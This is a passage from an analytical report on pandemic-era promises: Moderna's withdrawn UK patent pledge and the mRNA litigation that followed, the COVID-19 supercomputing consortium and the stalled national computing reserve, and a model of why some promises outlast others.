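| Moderna | Vaccine supply in Britain was no longer a barrier | July 2021 | About 9 months |
| Richards | Moderna published its update | 7 March 2022 | 17 months |
| Pfizer and BioNTech | WHO ended the emergency | 5 May 2023 | Almost 31 months |

The pledge thus lasted a little over half the time from its announcement to the end of the emergency. The money at stake was for sales in the 14 months between the judge's end date and the one Pfizer and BioNTech argued for. Moderna asked for no money for sales before the update, although it reserved the right to argue that earlier infringement had given its rivals a head start. It could claim for sales after 5 May 2023 whichever side won.

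Most of the British vaccination campaign took place while the consent was in force. By 16 February 2022, 91% of the population had received at least one dose and 66% had received three. This offers some reassurance that patents did not delay vaccination. It is weaker evidence that Moderna would keep a costly promise, because the company ended this one once it no longer saw supply as a problem in its richer markets.

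In the terms used for the other pledges, Moderna retracted its pledge for richer countries, since Richards found that the pledge had not expired before the update. For the 92 poorer countries, where Moderna had less to lose, the update replaced a temporary promise with one that had no end date.

### Contreras's objection

In *Moderna's U.K. Vaccine Patent Pledge Cut Short by Boilerplate*, Contreras (2024) welcomed the finding that the pledge had legal force while it lasted, but objected strongly to the rest of the ruling. He argued that the warning exists for securities law and "almost certainly played no role" in Moderna's original idea of the pledge, so Richards should have ignored it and let the pledge run until May 2023. He also fears that pledge makers may now feel free to drop promises that companies in telecommunications, computing, transport and agriculture depend on.

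The paragraph warning investors not to count on certain statements was not entirely standard. Moderna had adapted it to refer specifically to its "stance with respect to enforcement and licensing" of its patents during and after the pandemic. Whoever drafted it had thought about the pledge, at least enough to list it among those statements. Still, nobody at Moderna may have imagined that the paragraph would one day decide a patent case.

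More importantly, removing the paragraph would probably not have saved Pfizer and BioNTech. Richards would have had one less reason to find no offer, but he had separate reasons for finding no acceptance. He objected to the waiver argument because the promise was temporary, which had nothing to do with the paragraph. Ordinary consent would still have been revocable. In each case the problem was that the pledge had not changed what the two companies did.

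The objection is much stronger for a manufacturer that was not in court. If a company had built a factory in 2021 because Moderna had promised not to sue, it could have shown that it accepted the offer and relied on it. The warning paragraph might then have been the only obstacle to a binding contract. Pledges are supposed to encourage this sort of company, but on Richards's reading, it should have asked for a written agreement first.

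Contreras thinks Pfizer relied on the pledge when it set its price. In 2022 he wrote that Pfizer would have made its vaccine anyway, but "certainly would have priced it differently" if it had expected to pay Moderna a royalty. If he is right, Pfizer lost money by believing Moderna, which could count as reliance.

The concession does not strictly exclude this, since it was about making the vaccine. But Pfizer and BioNTech did not argue this at trial, and they had already dropped the defences it would have helped most. The timing also weakens the argument. Britain had agreed to buy 30 million doses in July 2020, and Pfizer signed supply agreements with the government on 12 October, four days after the pledge. Unless the price was still open in those four days, the pledge cannot have affected it. Later orders would support Contreras's argument better.

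Pfizer and BioNTech also insisted that they were using their own technology, which is in some tension with relying on Moderna's promise. A company that expects to owe nothing has little reason to add a royalty to its price, although a cautious one might allow for losing in court. Only Pfizer's internal pricing documents could settle this. Contreras's claim is plausible, but Pfizer was in the best position to prove it and chose not to try, so it is hard to agree that reliance "should not be hard" to show.

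His worry about other pledges is reasonable, but the ruling does not bind American courts, where many disputes about such pledges would take place. It matters most for promises that exist only as press releases from listed companies, which are likely to contain a similar warning. In *Patent judgments highlight ramifications of Covid vaccine pledges*, the law firm Pinsent Masons advises companies to keep checking whether they need a licence instead of relying on what a competitor said in an emergency.

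### The patent cases since the ruling

Moderna also won the more important half of the patent trial. Meade held that its patent on a chemically modified form of mRNA was valid, and Pfizer and BioNTech had admitted that they infringed it if it was valid. He found a second patent, on mRNA vaccines against the family of viruses that includes COVID-19, invalid. The Court of Appeal upheld the first patent on 1 August 2025, as Goodwin's *UK Court of Appeal Upholds Moderna mRNA Patent Against Pfizer/BioNTech* (2025) reports. On 8 December the UK Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal, according to its case page, *BioNTech Manufacturing GmbH and another v ModernaTX Inc and others* (2025).

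Those appeals concerned the patent. Klos (2025), in the legal news service JUVE Patent, describes the trial over the pledge as concluded. JUVE Patent's *Moderna takes first win in UK trials with Pfizer and BioNTech* explains that the two rulings together make Pfizer and BioNTech liable to Moderna for damages on British sales from 8 March 2022.

Moderna has done less well elsewhere. The table gives the latest known position of its cases against Pfizer and BioNTech outside Britain.

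| Where | What happened to Moderna's patents |
|---|---|
| Germany | In March 2025 a Düsseldorf court ordered Pfizer and BioNTech to disclose their prices and profits and to pay damages. They appealed. |
| Netherlands | In December 2023 a court in The Hague revoked the Dutch part of the patent that Moderna won on in Britain. Moderna's appeal was due for a hearing in September 2025. |
| European Patent Office | The office upheld that patent in amended form in 2024, and Pfizer and BioNTech appealed. It revoked the second patent and dismissed Moderna's appeal in January 2026. |
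| United States | In March 2025 the patent office's appeal board struck down two of the three patents in the Massachusetts case. Moderna's appeal was still pending in July 2026. |

The European Patent Office ruled on the second European patent in *T 0201/24 (Coronavirus vaccine/MODERNA)* (2026). According to Klos, the German appeal court was likely to wait for the office's ruling on the first patent.

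The Massachusetts case is the most likely to test the pledge again. Wolters Kluwer called Richards's ruling the first anywhere on Moderna's pledge and noted that Pfizer and BioNTech were making similar arguments in the United States. One patent remains in that case whatever happens to the other two. Crowell & Moring's *USPTO Finds Claims of Two of Moderna’s mRNA Patents Unpatentable* says the court may have to decide whether the pledge gave the two companies an implied licence. Pfizer and BioNTech would probably find that hard to establish, because they told an English court that they did not rely on the pledge.

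### Moderna as a defendant

On 19 February 2026, BioNTech sued Moderna in Delaware over mNEXSPIKE, Moderna's newer COVID-19 vaccine, according to Insurance Journal's *BioNTech Sues Moderna for Patent Infringement Over COVID Shots* (2026). The patent at issue covers a shorter mRNA design that allows a lower dose. In November, BioNTech brought a claim for damages in Barcelona against Moderna and two manufacturers, Rovi and Recipharm, according to Economía Digital's *BioNTech denuncia en Barcelona a Rovi y Moderna por la patente* (2026).

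The most expensive case was over the vaccine's delivery system. mRNA breaks down easily, so vaccine makers wrap it in tiny droplets of fat called lipid nanoparticles. Arbutus and Genevant, which invented part of this system and hold patents on it, sued Moderna in 2022. They settled in March 2026, less than a week before a jury trial. Moderna agreed to pay $950 million, and up to $1.3 billion more if it lost an appeal on one remaining question, according to Bloomberg Law's *Moderna Vaccine Patent Deal Sets Up High-Stakes Immunity Appeal* (2026).

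That question concerns Section 1498, a US law from the First World War era. If a company uses somebody else's patent while working for the US government, the patent owner has to seek compensation from the government instead of suing the company. The trial judge held that this protected Moderna for about 6.2 million doses given directly to government employees, but not for doses distributed more widely. At the appeal hearing in November 2026, one judge repeatedly asked why Moderna's vaccine work was not "for the government", according to Law360's *In Moderna Row, Fed. Circ. Mulls What's 'For The Government'*.

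A statute of this kind has an advantage over a pledge because a competitor can't withdraw it. But Moderna learned how far the statute protected it only after years of litigation, and Richards criticised Moderna's own pledge for the same uncertainty. Arti Rai, a law professor at Duke University, told Bloomberg Law that companies might be reluctant to sign emergency supply contracts without protection from patent suits.

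CureVac, a German mRNA company that BioNTech bought in December 2025, sued Moderna in 2026 over ten patents. Moderna's response included a complaint about a broken promise not to assert patents, according to ip fray's *Moderna calls itself the “true innovator” in response to CureVac* (2026), so Moderna has now both faced and made this argument. Law360's *GSK, Moderna End COVID Vaccine Patent Fight In Delaware* reports that the drug company GSK ended its Delaware suits against Moderna in November 2026 in a settlement in which each licensed patents to the other.

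Patent owners' reluctance to force rival vaccines off the market has outlasted the pledge. *A return to normalcy* (Noonan, July 2026) found that no plaintiff in any of the mRNA vaccine disputes had asked for an injunction, a court order that would do this. *Quo Vadis mRNA Vaccine Technology?* (MBHB, 2026), a US law firm's survey of the cases, attributes this to the ethical positions that patent owners took during the pandemic.

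That may be part of the reason, but not seeking an injunction also suited the plaintiffs. They could claim a share of a competitor's sales without forcing its vaccine off the market, which would have brought them terrible publicity, as Labrador received over test kits. Nothing obliges patent owners to keep holding back, and their restraint would be tested only if one of them stood to gain more from an injunction than from royalties.

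### The drafting faults

Moderna could withdraw its promise because of what it had written and what it had left out. Some of these may have been oversights, but together they gave the company a great deal of freedom. A manufacturer reading a similar pledge could check for the following faults, starting with the most serious:

- Moderna listed its promise among the statements that were "neither promises nor guarantees". Leaving the promise off that list, or saying that the warning was only for investors, would have removed Richards's main reason for finding that there was no offer.
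- Manufacturers had no way to accept. If Moderna had asked them to send a short notice, Pfizer and BioNTech would have had to decide in 2020 whether they were relying on the pledge, and a judge would not have had to guess from their conduct.
- Moderna did not say that the promise was irrevocable. Without a contract, Richards treated its consent like any other, which the person who gives it can take back.
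- There was no notice period, so the consent ended on the day of the update. Even six months would have given manufacturers time to negotiate a licence or sell their stock.
- "While the pandemic continues" did not identify an end date. Naming the WHO emergency would have supplied one, and a fixed latest date would have covered the possibility that WHO never declared an end.
- Moderna asked for nothing in return. A small obligation, such as reporting the number of doses made, would have helped to show that the two sides had exchanged something.
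- The pledge did not specify which country's law applied. The parties had to argue about English, Massachusetts and US federal law, and a waiver that might have worked in an American court was no use in London.

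## Shared supercomputers: the COVID-19 computing consortium

Moderna's pledge could have helped its competitors. The computer companies that lent researchers time on their machines in 2020 took much less risk, and they kept lending it until few researchers were requesting it. Their COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium gave more than 100 research projects free use of some of the world's fastest supercomputers. A supercomputer links thousands of processors to work on one large problem, such as searching billions of molecules for a few that might block the virus.

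### One week in March

Before the consortium existed, several American institutions had made separate offers of computing power. On 5 March 2020 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research, opened its computers to COVID-19 projects. Google was offering $20 million in cloud computing credits, and Amazon, Microsoft and the Department of Energy had their own programs. Researchers had to know about each offer and apply to it separately.

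In *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* (2022), Brase, Campbell and colleagues, who were among the consortium's leaders, date the idea of combining these efforts to 11 and 12 March 2020, when IBM began exploring it. Over the following weekend IBM won the support of the national laboratories of the Department of Energy, which then operated the world's two most powerful supercomputers. On 17 March Dario Gil, the head of IBM Research, took the proposal to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and on 22 March President Trump announced the consortium. The first research proposal arrived two days later, and the first project started on 26 March.

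Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, which compete to sell cloud computing, were founding members, as was the computer maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise. The rival chip makers AMD and NVIDIA joined in April, and Intel and Dell also became members. Including universities, government laboratories and foreign computing centres, the consortium grew to 43 members.

The consortium's members worked together without a formal legal agreement. Each accepted a short statement of intent, agreeing to lend its machines and expertise free of charge, take part at its own risk and not try to restrict the others.

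Jake Taylor, who organised the consortium for the White House, thought that trust had allowed it to form in a week. In the Belfer Center's *Research Communities*, he compares it with a quantum technology partnership that took him three years to build. By 2020 his office had spent a long time working with the same companies and agencies on a national computing strategy, so he already knew whom to call.

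### How researchers got time on a machine

The organisers also took all applications through existing software from XSEDE, an NSF-funded programme that shares supercomputers among academic researchers. That software was already handling nearly 2,000 requests a year.

An application went through three stages:

1. Scientists reviewed a proposal of about three pages. They considered how much it could help the COVID-19 response, whether the method would work, whether it needed a supercomputer, how experienced the team was and how much computing it would use.
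2. A committee of members that were supplying machines matched each recommended proposal to a suitable one. Researchers could ask for a particular machine if they already knew how to use it.
3. The researcher went through the usual approval process of the institution that owned the machine, which was the only stage that involved signing an agreement.

The organisers had expected the third stage to be slow, but it typically took a day or two. Thomas Cheatham, a professor at the University of Utah, said in Nextgov's *Inside the U.S.-Led COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* that immediate access had helped his team as much as the amount of computing time. The team applied on a Sunday and had approval by Tuesday.

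Competitors gave up very little under this design. Amazon and Google each gave research teams credits on their own clouds, without having to give each other anything. Running a simulation on a rented processor reveals almost nothing about how its owner designed it or manages its data centres. The cloud companies also got their processors back as soon as each job finished, whereas a vaccine maker that teaches its process to another manufacturer cannot take that knowledge back. The companies may have gained future customers too, since the consortium introduced new groups of researchers to their services.

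The consortium protected its users' secrets more crudely, by accepting only work they were willing to publish. It had no agreement on intellectual property, and its machines were a mix of public and private. A drug company that wanted to keep its results confidential therefore could not use it. Brase and colleagues think this probably reduced the consortium's impact, particularly on treatments and patient care.

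### What the members supplied

Supercomputer speed is usually measured in petaflops. One petaflop is a million billion calculations per second. The table combines launch figures from the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *DOE provides more detail on COVID-19 supercomputing consortium* (2020) with later ones from Nextgov, the consortium's leaders and its website.

| Date | Capacity in petaflops | Proposals | Projects |
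|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, March 2020 | More than 330 | First on 24 March | First on 26 March |
| July 2020 | At least 485 | 148 | 78 approved, of which 68 were running |
| November 2020 | 600 | 175 | 91 active |
| Final figures | 603 | More than 200 | 114 |

The capacity column is the least informative because it counts the full power of machines that members had agreed to share, and most of those machines had other users. The Summit supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory accounts for 200 of the final 603 petaflops. When Japan's Fugaku joined in the summer of 2020, the organisers did not yet know how much of it they could use.

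Nobody can work out from the published figures how much computing time the members donated, because each kept its own accounts and the organisers never had time to connect them. Brase and colleagues regret this because a shared system would have shown how much researchers were using. The number of projects is a better guide, although it counts small and very large simulations equally.

Most of the demand came early. Researchers submitted 100 proposals by 9 May 2020, less than seven weeks after the launch. They submitted about 48 more by 1 July, but only about 27 between then and November. At least 91 of the final 114 projects (about 80%) were under way within the first eight months.

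### The turn towards patients

In November 2020 the consortium entered what its leaders called a second phase, giving priority to projects that could improve patients' outcomes within six months, such as studies of how patients respond to the virus or of combinations of existing drugs. Jamie Thomas, an IBM manager, explained in Nextgov's *COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium Shifts Focus to Patient Outcomes* that much more anonymised patient data had become available. According to Taylor, the organisers had from the start asked for results within six months, so only the emphasis on patients was new.

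The change does not seem to have solved the problem. Brase and colleagues, writing more than a year later, call the consortium's direct effect on the pandemic "mixed" and describe projects on patient care as less successful than the rest. They suggest this was because medical teams had less experience with supercomputers, restrictions on patient data got in the way, and the consortium had few links to the doctors and agencies responding to the disease. With hindsight, they would have involved the National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention much earlier.

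Some projects produced practical results. Researchers at Duke University simulated airflow through a device that let two patients share a ventilator, and used the work to apply for emergency authorisation. A team in San Diego published county-level forecasts of hospital demand on the California health department's website. A University of Tennessee team identified three approved drugs that stopped the live virus from infecting cells, two of which were in clinical trials when the consortium's leaders wrote. By the end of 2021 the projects had produced more than 70 publications, datasets and other products.

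The leaders chose these examples themselves, and none shows what the researchers would have done without the consortium. Many academic teams could already apply to XSEDE or the national laboratories, so part of the benefit was getting computing time in days rather than months. That speed could matter much more in April 2020 than in 2022.

### Who paid for the free computing

Paul Dabbar, then a senior official at the Department of Energy, told Nextgov that electricity, cooling and other running costs were "relatively minor" compared with the cost of building the machines, which taxpayers had already paid for. He described the consortium as essentially a volunteer organisation.

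The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government, gives a less positive account in *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021). It reports that the improvised arrangement significantly affected its staff's workloads, took computing time away from the machines' usual users and delayed their projects. The two accounts are compatible, because Dabbar was counting the cost of running the machines and the council was counting the research that was displaced. The council gives no figures, so it is unclear how serious the delays were.

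The agreements the organisers had skipped also caused problems later. Nobody had arranged in advance for researchers to use confidential medical data, and the government had no standing authorisation for outsiders to use its supercomputers in an emergency. Department of Energy slides presented in 2022 list data-sharing agreements and an intellectual property policy among the things to prepare before the next crisis. Settling these in March 2020 would have delayed the launch, perhaps by months, so the organisers were probably right to start without them. But they were harder to add once more than 40 institutions had joined on simpler terms.

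### The end of the offer

The consortium stopped taking requests on 1 May 2022, according to its website, *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium*. Researchers who already had time on a machine kept it for the period they had been promised. It stopped a year before WHO ended the emergency, but the members had not tied their offer to the emergency's end. Since they honoured what they had granted, it would be harsh to call the offer retracted.

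Nobody seems to have fought to keep the consortium open. Government computing specialists recalled in 2024 that it had shrunk gradually as applications fell. By the time that happened, vaccines and treatments were available, and the leaders had turned their attention to a permanent replacement.

### Standing capacity or improvisation

The consortium was improvised, with institutions diverting machines and staff from other work after the emergency had begun. The alternative is standing capacity, meaning machines, staff and agreements paid for in advance and kept ready. But even the improvised consortium was quick because it could draw on publicly funded supercomputers, an application system and professional relationships that already existed.

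PRACE, a partnership of European countries, already awarded time on its members' supercomputers through regular competitions, so it could speed up that process with a fast-track call for COVID-19 projects. The Americans first had to bring companies, universities and several government agencies together. Their consortium listed the PRACE effort as a collaborator with which it shared what it learned, and computing centres in Britain, Sweden and Switzerland joined the consortium directly. Brase and colleagues give no results for the European call, so it is unclear from their account which approach supported better research.

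American officials wanted standing computing capacity for the next emergency. In December 2020 the White House science office asked for ideas on a National Strategic Computing Reserve. Four of the seven responses came from the consortium's executive committee or its members, so most of the input was from people who already supported the idea.

The council published its blueprint for the reserve in October 2021. It modelled the reserve on the US Merchant Marine, whose civilian ships and crews the government can call on in wartime. A programme office would recruit suppliers, negotiate agreements, define what counts as an emergency and hold at least one exercise a year. It would also manage the return to normal work afterwards, which the consortium had not planned for. Hewlett Packard Enterprise had suggested barring suppliers from opting out when the reserve needed their machines, a much stronger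 commitment than the consortium's statement of intent.

The council estimated that the office would cost $2 million a year and the software connecting the machines another $2 million. Most of the expense would be spare capacity, which it estimated would add 20% to an agency's spending on computing. The agency's researchers could use the extra machines in quiet years, and in return they would give up a much larger share of the agency's computing during an emergency.

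### A reserve without an owner

Almost three years later the reserve still existed mainly as a proposal. On 21 August 2024 the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a research centre that advises the White House, held a tabletop exercise in which 20 specialists, mostly from government, talked through imaginary crises: a large leak of liquefied natural gas in Chesapeake Bay and an eruption of Mount Rainier. *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) describes the reserve as "not yet an operational entity".

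The participants had not settled what the reserve was for. The Federal Emergency Management Agency has more than a dozen emergencies in effect at a time, so some disasters would be too small to qualify, but a reserve that waited for another COVID-19 might never be used. They also had to choose between helping scientists study a disaster and helping officials respond to it, for example by planning evacuation routes.

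The main obstacle was getting legal authority. An agency may need new permission to lend its machines or share data with another agency, and that can take months even during a crisis. The participants thought the technical problems were easier. They also said that the consortium had depended on volunteers in extraordinary circumstances, and that people might not put the same effort into a permanent reserve.

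A second meeting, the DECIDE workshop, brought together government, university and company researchers in March 2025 and reached a similar conclusion. Its report (2025) found "a clear need to create and establish" the reserve. It recommended two exercises a year, standing teams with funding for several years, and a new body to coordinate the work. The blueprint had already called for these measures in 2021.

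The reserve has a pilot programme office attached to NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research. The only activities listed on the office's NITRD page are the 2024 exercise and the 2025 workshop. The reserve is not among the twelve programme areas in the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), which sets out a request for $7.8 billion, though an agency could be paying for some preparation within one of them. There is no public sign that the government has bought spare capacity for the reserve or ever activated it.

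Lack of money may not be the whole explanation. Applications to the consortium dwindled before it closed, and officials may reasonably have doubted that the next emergency would need supercomputers. Still, the government never clearly decided against the reserve. It paid for meetings where experts agreed the reserve was needed, but it gave no agency the machines, legal powers and responsibility to run it.

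The idea of stockpiling computing power has since returned. In a 2026 letter, OpenAI urged the US government to secure computing power in advance, comparing this to the national petroleum reserve. The aim was to ensure that the government could use the most advanced AI models, whereas the consortium had lent machines to outside researchers.

The consortium's procedures have outlasted its emergency role. NSF launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024, giving researchers access to computing and other resources from companies including NVIDIA, Microsoft and OpenAI. NSF granted up to $897,000 for a project to adapt the consortium's policies, procedures and tools to the pilot, including its methods of reviewing proposals and allocating resources. The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but Government Executive (2026) reports that it is becoming a permanent part of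 NSF's research infrastructure. Two former consortium members, the San Diego Supercomputer Center and the Texas Advanced Computing Center, will lead its operations centre.

That scheme has an agency in charge and researchers who want computing time every year. An emergency reserve has few users between emergencies, so its value is hardest to show during the years when there is time to build it. The blueprint's extra 20% would have given ordinary researchers a reason to support the reserve in those years, but it was also the most expensive part of the plan.

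## Why some promises lasted longer than others

The computing consortium closed when few researchers were still applying, but Moderna withdrew its pledge because it wanted to be paid. The table sorts these and the other promises of 2020 by outcome, except for a few very small ones, such as a university's design for a nasal swab. Some promises fit two outcomes, and four fit none.

| Outcome | Promise | Stated end | Actual end | Evidence of use |
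|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | Free access to papers (Wellcome statement) | End of the outbreak, at the earliest | Varied; some paywalls were back by June 2022 | About 90% of papers were free to read |
| Expired | Papers for reuse in PubMed Central | Set by each publisher | 2023 for some articles; most remain | Over 350,000 articles |
| Expired | Medtronic's ventilator files | End of the WHO emergency or late 2024, whichever was later | Late 2024 | Registered downloads |
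| Expired | Gilead's free remdesivir licences | End of the emergency, or approval of another drug or a vaccine | Between December 2020 and May 2023 | 9 generic manufacturers |
| Expired | Free antiviral licences through the Medicines Patent Pool | End of the emergency, then royalties | 5 May 2023, though the licences continue | 7 to 36 generic manufacturers per drug |
| Expired | CARE's screening of compounds | March 2025 | March 2025 | Over 1.5 million molecules screened |
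| Expired and apparently unused | Open COVID Pledge | 1 January 2023 at the latest, in most licences | 1 January 2023 | No manufacturer named |
| Expired and apparently unused | Japanese declaration | End of the emergency | 5 May 2023, earlier for Fujitsu | No user named |
| Retracted | Moderna's patent pledge, for richer countries | "While the pandemic continues" | 7 March 2022 | Pfizer and BioNTech sold vaccines under it but denied relying on it |
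| Unperformed | Preprints and data (Wellcome statement) | None | Signatories never fully met it | Preprints for 12% of papers in signatory journals and almost 20% of those with signatory funders or institutions; 22–24% of signatories' data statements named a repository |
| Unperformed | Oxford's non-exclusive licences, for its vaccine | End of the pandemic, as WHO defined it | Within weeks | AstraZeneca received an exclusive licence |
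| Unperformed or unrecorded | Drug companies' compound libraries | None | Unknown | No public record of deliveries |
| Unused | Harvard, MIT and Stanford licences | Shortly after the pandemic | Unclear | No public record of licences |
| Unused | Berkeley genomics institute's licences | End of the patents | Still open | No known licensee |
| Succeeded | eLife's preprint policy | None | Permanent rule since July 2021 | Every paper eLife reviews |
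| Succeeded | WHO's technology pool | None | Replaced in January 2024 | One known manufacturer |
| Succeeded | COVID R&D Alliance | None | Led to INTREPID, launched in 2023 | Over 4,500 compounds screened |
| Succeeded in part | Computing consortium | None | Closed to new requests on 1 May 2022 | Over 100 projects |
| No known end | AbbVie's Kaletra patents | None | None known | Israel had already allowed generic imports |
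| No known end | Labrador's free licences for tests | None | None known | Labrador dropped its suit against two test makers |
| No known end | Smiths Group's ventilator designs | Not published | Unknown | Offered only to a UK consortium |
| None fits | Manuscripts sent to WHO | None | Ended with WHO's agreement, by November 2020 at one large publisher | WHO received more than it could handle |

Moderna is the only company that clearly retracted its promise, although some of the publishers that restored paywalls by June 2022 may also have broken theirs. More often, a promise had no known users, as with five of the 22, including the two largest patent pledges, though these may have had unrecorded users.

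### What makes a promise credible

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why even a sincere promise may not be credible. His example is a kidnapper who wants to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim promises to stay silent and means it, but once he is free he will have no reason to keep his word, so the kidnapper can't believe him. Schelling's solution is for the victim to make his promise credible, and so win his release, by confessing a shameful act that the kidnapper could expose if the victim went to the police.

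Schelling applied the same reasoning to companies. A company benefits from being open to lawsuits, because few people would lend to it or sign a contract with it if they could not sue it. Moderna's press release, as the High Court read it, gave other vaccine makers nothing to sue over.

Firms can also hold one another to a promise without going to court if they expect to keep dealing with each other. The economist James Friedman showed in 1971 that competitors can keep cooperating without a contract if they care enough about the future and expect the cooperation to stop once somebody cheats. This works less well when everyone knows when the dealings will end. In the last round, a firm has no future cooperation to lose by cheating. The others can foresee this, so they have less reason to cooperate in the round before.

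Eric von Hippel reported in 1987 that engineers at rival American steel mills regularly traded secret know-how informally, each expecting the favour to be returned. But in 2003, Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn analysed agreements to share information about computer security and concluded that, without some added incentive, each firm would try to benefit from the others' information while holding back its own.

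Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's safety and environmental code, is an example of a joint promise without penalties. The industry's trade association adopted it in October 1989, after the Bhopal disaster and a decade in which the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. All of the association's roughly 180 members had to accept the code, which contained over 100 management practices. But each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

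King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the pollution each factory released with what they estimated it should release given its size and type of business. Members were dirtier than expected when the programme began. Over the next six years they improved more slowly than non-members, even though pollution from the industry as a whole fell by almost half. The difference was not statistically significant in a stricter test that allowed for fixed differences between companies, so the safer conclusion is that the programme did not make its members improve faster.

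King and Lenox contrast this with the nuclear power industry, whose operators formed their own safety institute. The institute covered fewer companies, and they competed less because the government regulated them heavily. It could also turn to the regulator, and twice passed on its own critical assessment of a member. In one of those cases the regulator ordered a shutdown. It is harder for a trade association to punish members itself, partly because antitrust law limits what competitors may do to each other.

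Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, names adverse selection, moral hazard and free riding as the main obstacles to such codes. Poor performers join to improve their image, members do less than they promised because nobody checks, and outsiders benefit from the better reputation that members pay for. The chemical industry has since introduced checks. According to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Overview*, companies must now have outside auditors confirm that they have carried out the code. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, too early to show whether the audits helped.

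### A simple model of sharing

The following model is this report's own. It puts the ideas above into one formula, and its numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose several competing firms share information every month. Each firm gains r a month from what the others share and loses c a month by sharing its own, where r is larger than c. Each firm gives next month a weight of d, a number between 0 and 1, relative to this month. The weight is low if the firm is impatient or expects the arrangement to end soon.

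One month the firm has an item that would cost it C to share, and it considers keeping the item to itself.

1. Withholding the item saves the firm C now.
2. The other firms find out with probability q.
3. If they do, the firm pays a penalty P, such as a fine or damage to its reputation, and the others never share with it again.
4. Being shut out costs the firm r − c in every later month. Seen from today, that is worth d(r − c) for next month, d²(r − c) for the month after, and so on. Since d + d² + d³ + … equals d/(1 − d), the total loss is d(r − c)/(1 − d).
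5. The firm faces the penalty and the loss only if the others find out, so the expected cost of withholding is q[P + d(r − c)/(1 − d)].

The firm therefore shares the item when

C ≤ q[P + d(r − c)/(1 − d)].

Suppose r = 3 and c = 1, so the firm gains 2 a month from the arrangement. Sharing an ordinary item costs 1, but sharing information about a serious incident costs 20 because it reveals the firm's weaknesses to competitors and customers.

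| Situation | d | q | P | Highest cost at which the firm shares | Ordinary item (1) | Incident item (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms expect the arrangement to last | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 9 | Shared | Withheld |
| Emergency is ending | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.43 | Withheld | Withheld |
| Better detection only | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 16.2 | Shared | Withheld |
| Penalty only | 0.9 | 0.5 | 10 | 14 | Shared | Withheld |
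| Better detection and a penalty | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 | 25.2 | Shared | Shared |
| Both, but the emergency is ending | 0.3 | 0.9 | 10 | 9.8 | Shared | Withheld |

In the first row, the future gains are worth 0.9 × 2 / 0.1 = 18, and the firm has an even chance of losing them, so it will bear a cost of up to 9. In the second row, the future gains are worth about 0.86, and even ordinary sharing stops. With these numbers, ordinary sharing breaks down once d falls below 0.5. This can happen even if the firms are as honest and the information is as useful as before.

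A firm's record of routine sharing is weak evidence that it would share something damaging. In the first row, the firm reliably shares ordinary items but still hides the incident. Even certain detection would not change that by itself, because the firm would lose only 18 by hiding the incident but 20 by sharing it. One advantage of a penalty is that it does not shrink when the arrangement is about to end, as long as somebody will still be there to impose it.

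Most of the 2020 promises fit this model poorly because the benefits went only one way. IBM could use the other patents in the Open COVID Pledge whether or not it had contributed its own, and people who had never published anything could read the free papers. When nobody can be shut out, a firm that breaks its promise loses no future sharing, so the condition becomes C ≤ qP. A one-way promise should therefore last while keeping it costs the firm little, or while breaking it would be noticed and do the firm serious harm.

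### Five explanations

Commercial value best explains who made promises and how much they offered. Technology companies opened very large numbers of patents, but only for uses against COVID-19, which mostly lay outside their main business. The main vaccine makers stayed out. Moderna made its promise before it had a product to sell and withdrew it after sales had grown very large. The Open COVID Pledge also covered more than patents. Its licence barred owners from asserting "regulatory exclusivity", a period in which regulators hold back copies of a new drug even if no patent protects it (Open COVID Pledge, 2020). Giving this up could have cost a drug company a great deal of money, though it would have cost IBM nothing.

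Universities behaved partly like companies. *Voluntary Intellectual Property Pledges and COVID-19* reports that the vast majority of research institutions worldwide made no pledge. Contreras suggests that some wanted licence income, while others may have believed that an exclusive licence was the best way to get an invention to market.

AbbVie's pledge is harder to explain, because the company opened its patents worldwide, with no stated end, on a drug it was selling. But Israel had just overridden those patents, so AbbVie was giving up less. Gilead also faced pressure at home, where thirty state attorneys general asked the National Institutes of Health in August 2020 to let other manufacturers make remdesivir under Gilead's patents. Gilead had already licensed the drug for 127 countries, but not for its richest markets. Commercial value therefore explains fairly well how much the companies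 offered, but not why a pledge ended in January 2023 rather than in May.

The legal form of a promise mattered less often than lawyers might expect. Before the London ruling, Contreras argued in the Petrie-Flom Center's *No Take Backs* (2022) that a serious public statement, such as an official press release, is for all practical purposes legally binding. Richards then held that Moderna's statement was not binding. AbbVie also made its promise in an announcement without a licence, and there is no sign that it has withdrawn the promise. The two companies used much the same legal form, so form cannot explain why only AbbVie's promise lasted.

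The Open COVID licences were drafted far more carefully than either announcement. No company is known to have broken one, but this is weak evidence that the drafting worked, because hardly any of the pledgors had a reason to try. Negotiated licences for antiviral drugs are better evidence, since they involved valuable products and manufacturers could keep producing after the royalty-free period. The manufacturers had signed agreements, and after the emergency most of them owed the owner a royalty on at least some sales, so the owner also gained from continuing.

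Forgoing a patent is a stronger commitment than any licence, because it leaves the inventor with no right to enforce and nothing to withdraw later. Contreras reports that groups at Berkeley and the Broad Institute, which led early work on COVID-19 tests, avoided seeking patents on that work. Theirs was the strongest commitment in the record, but this approach works only for inventions that somebody will develop without exclusive rights.

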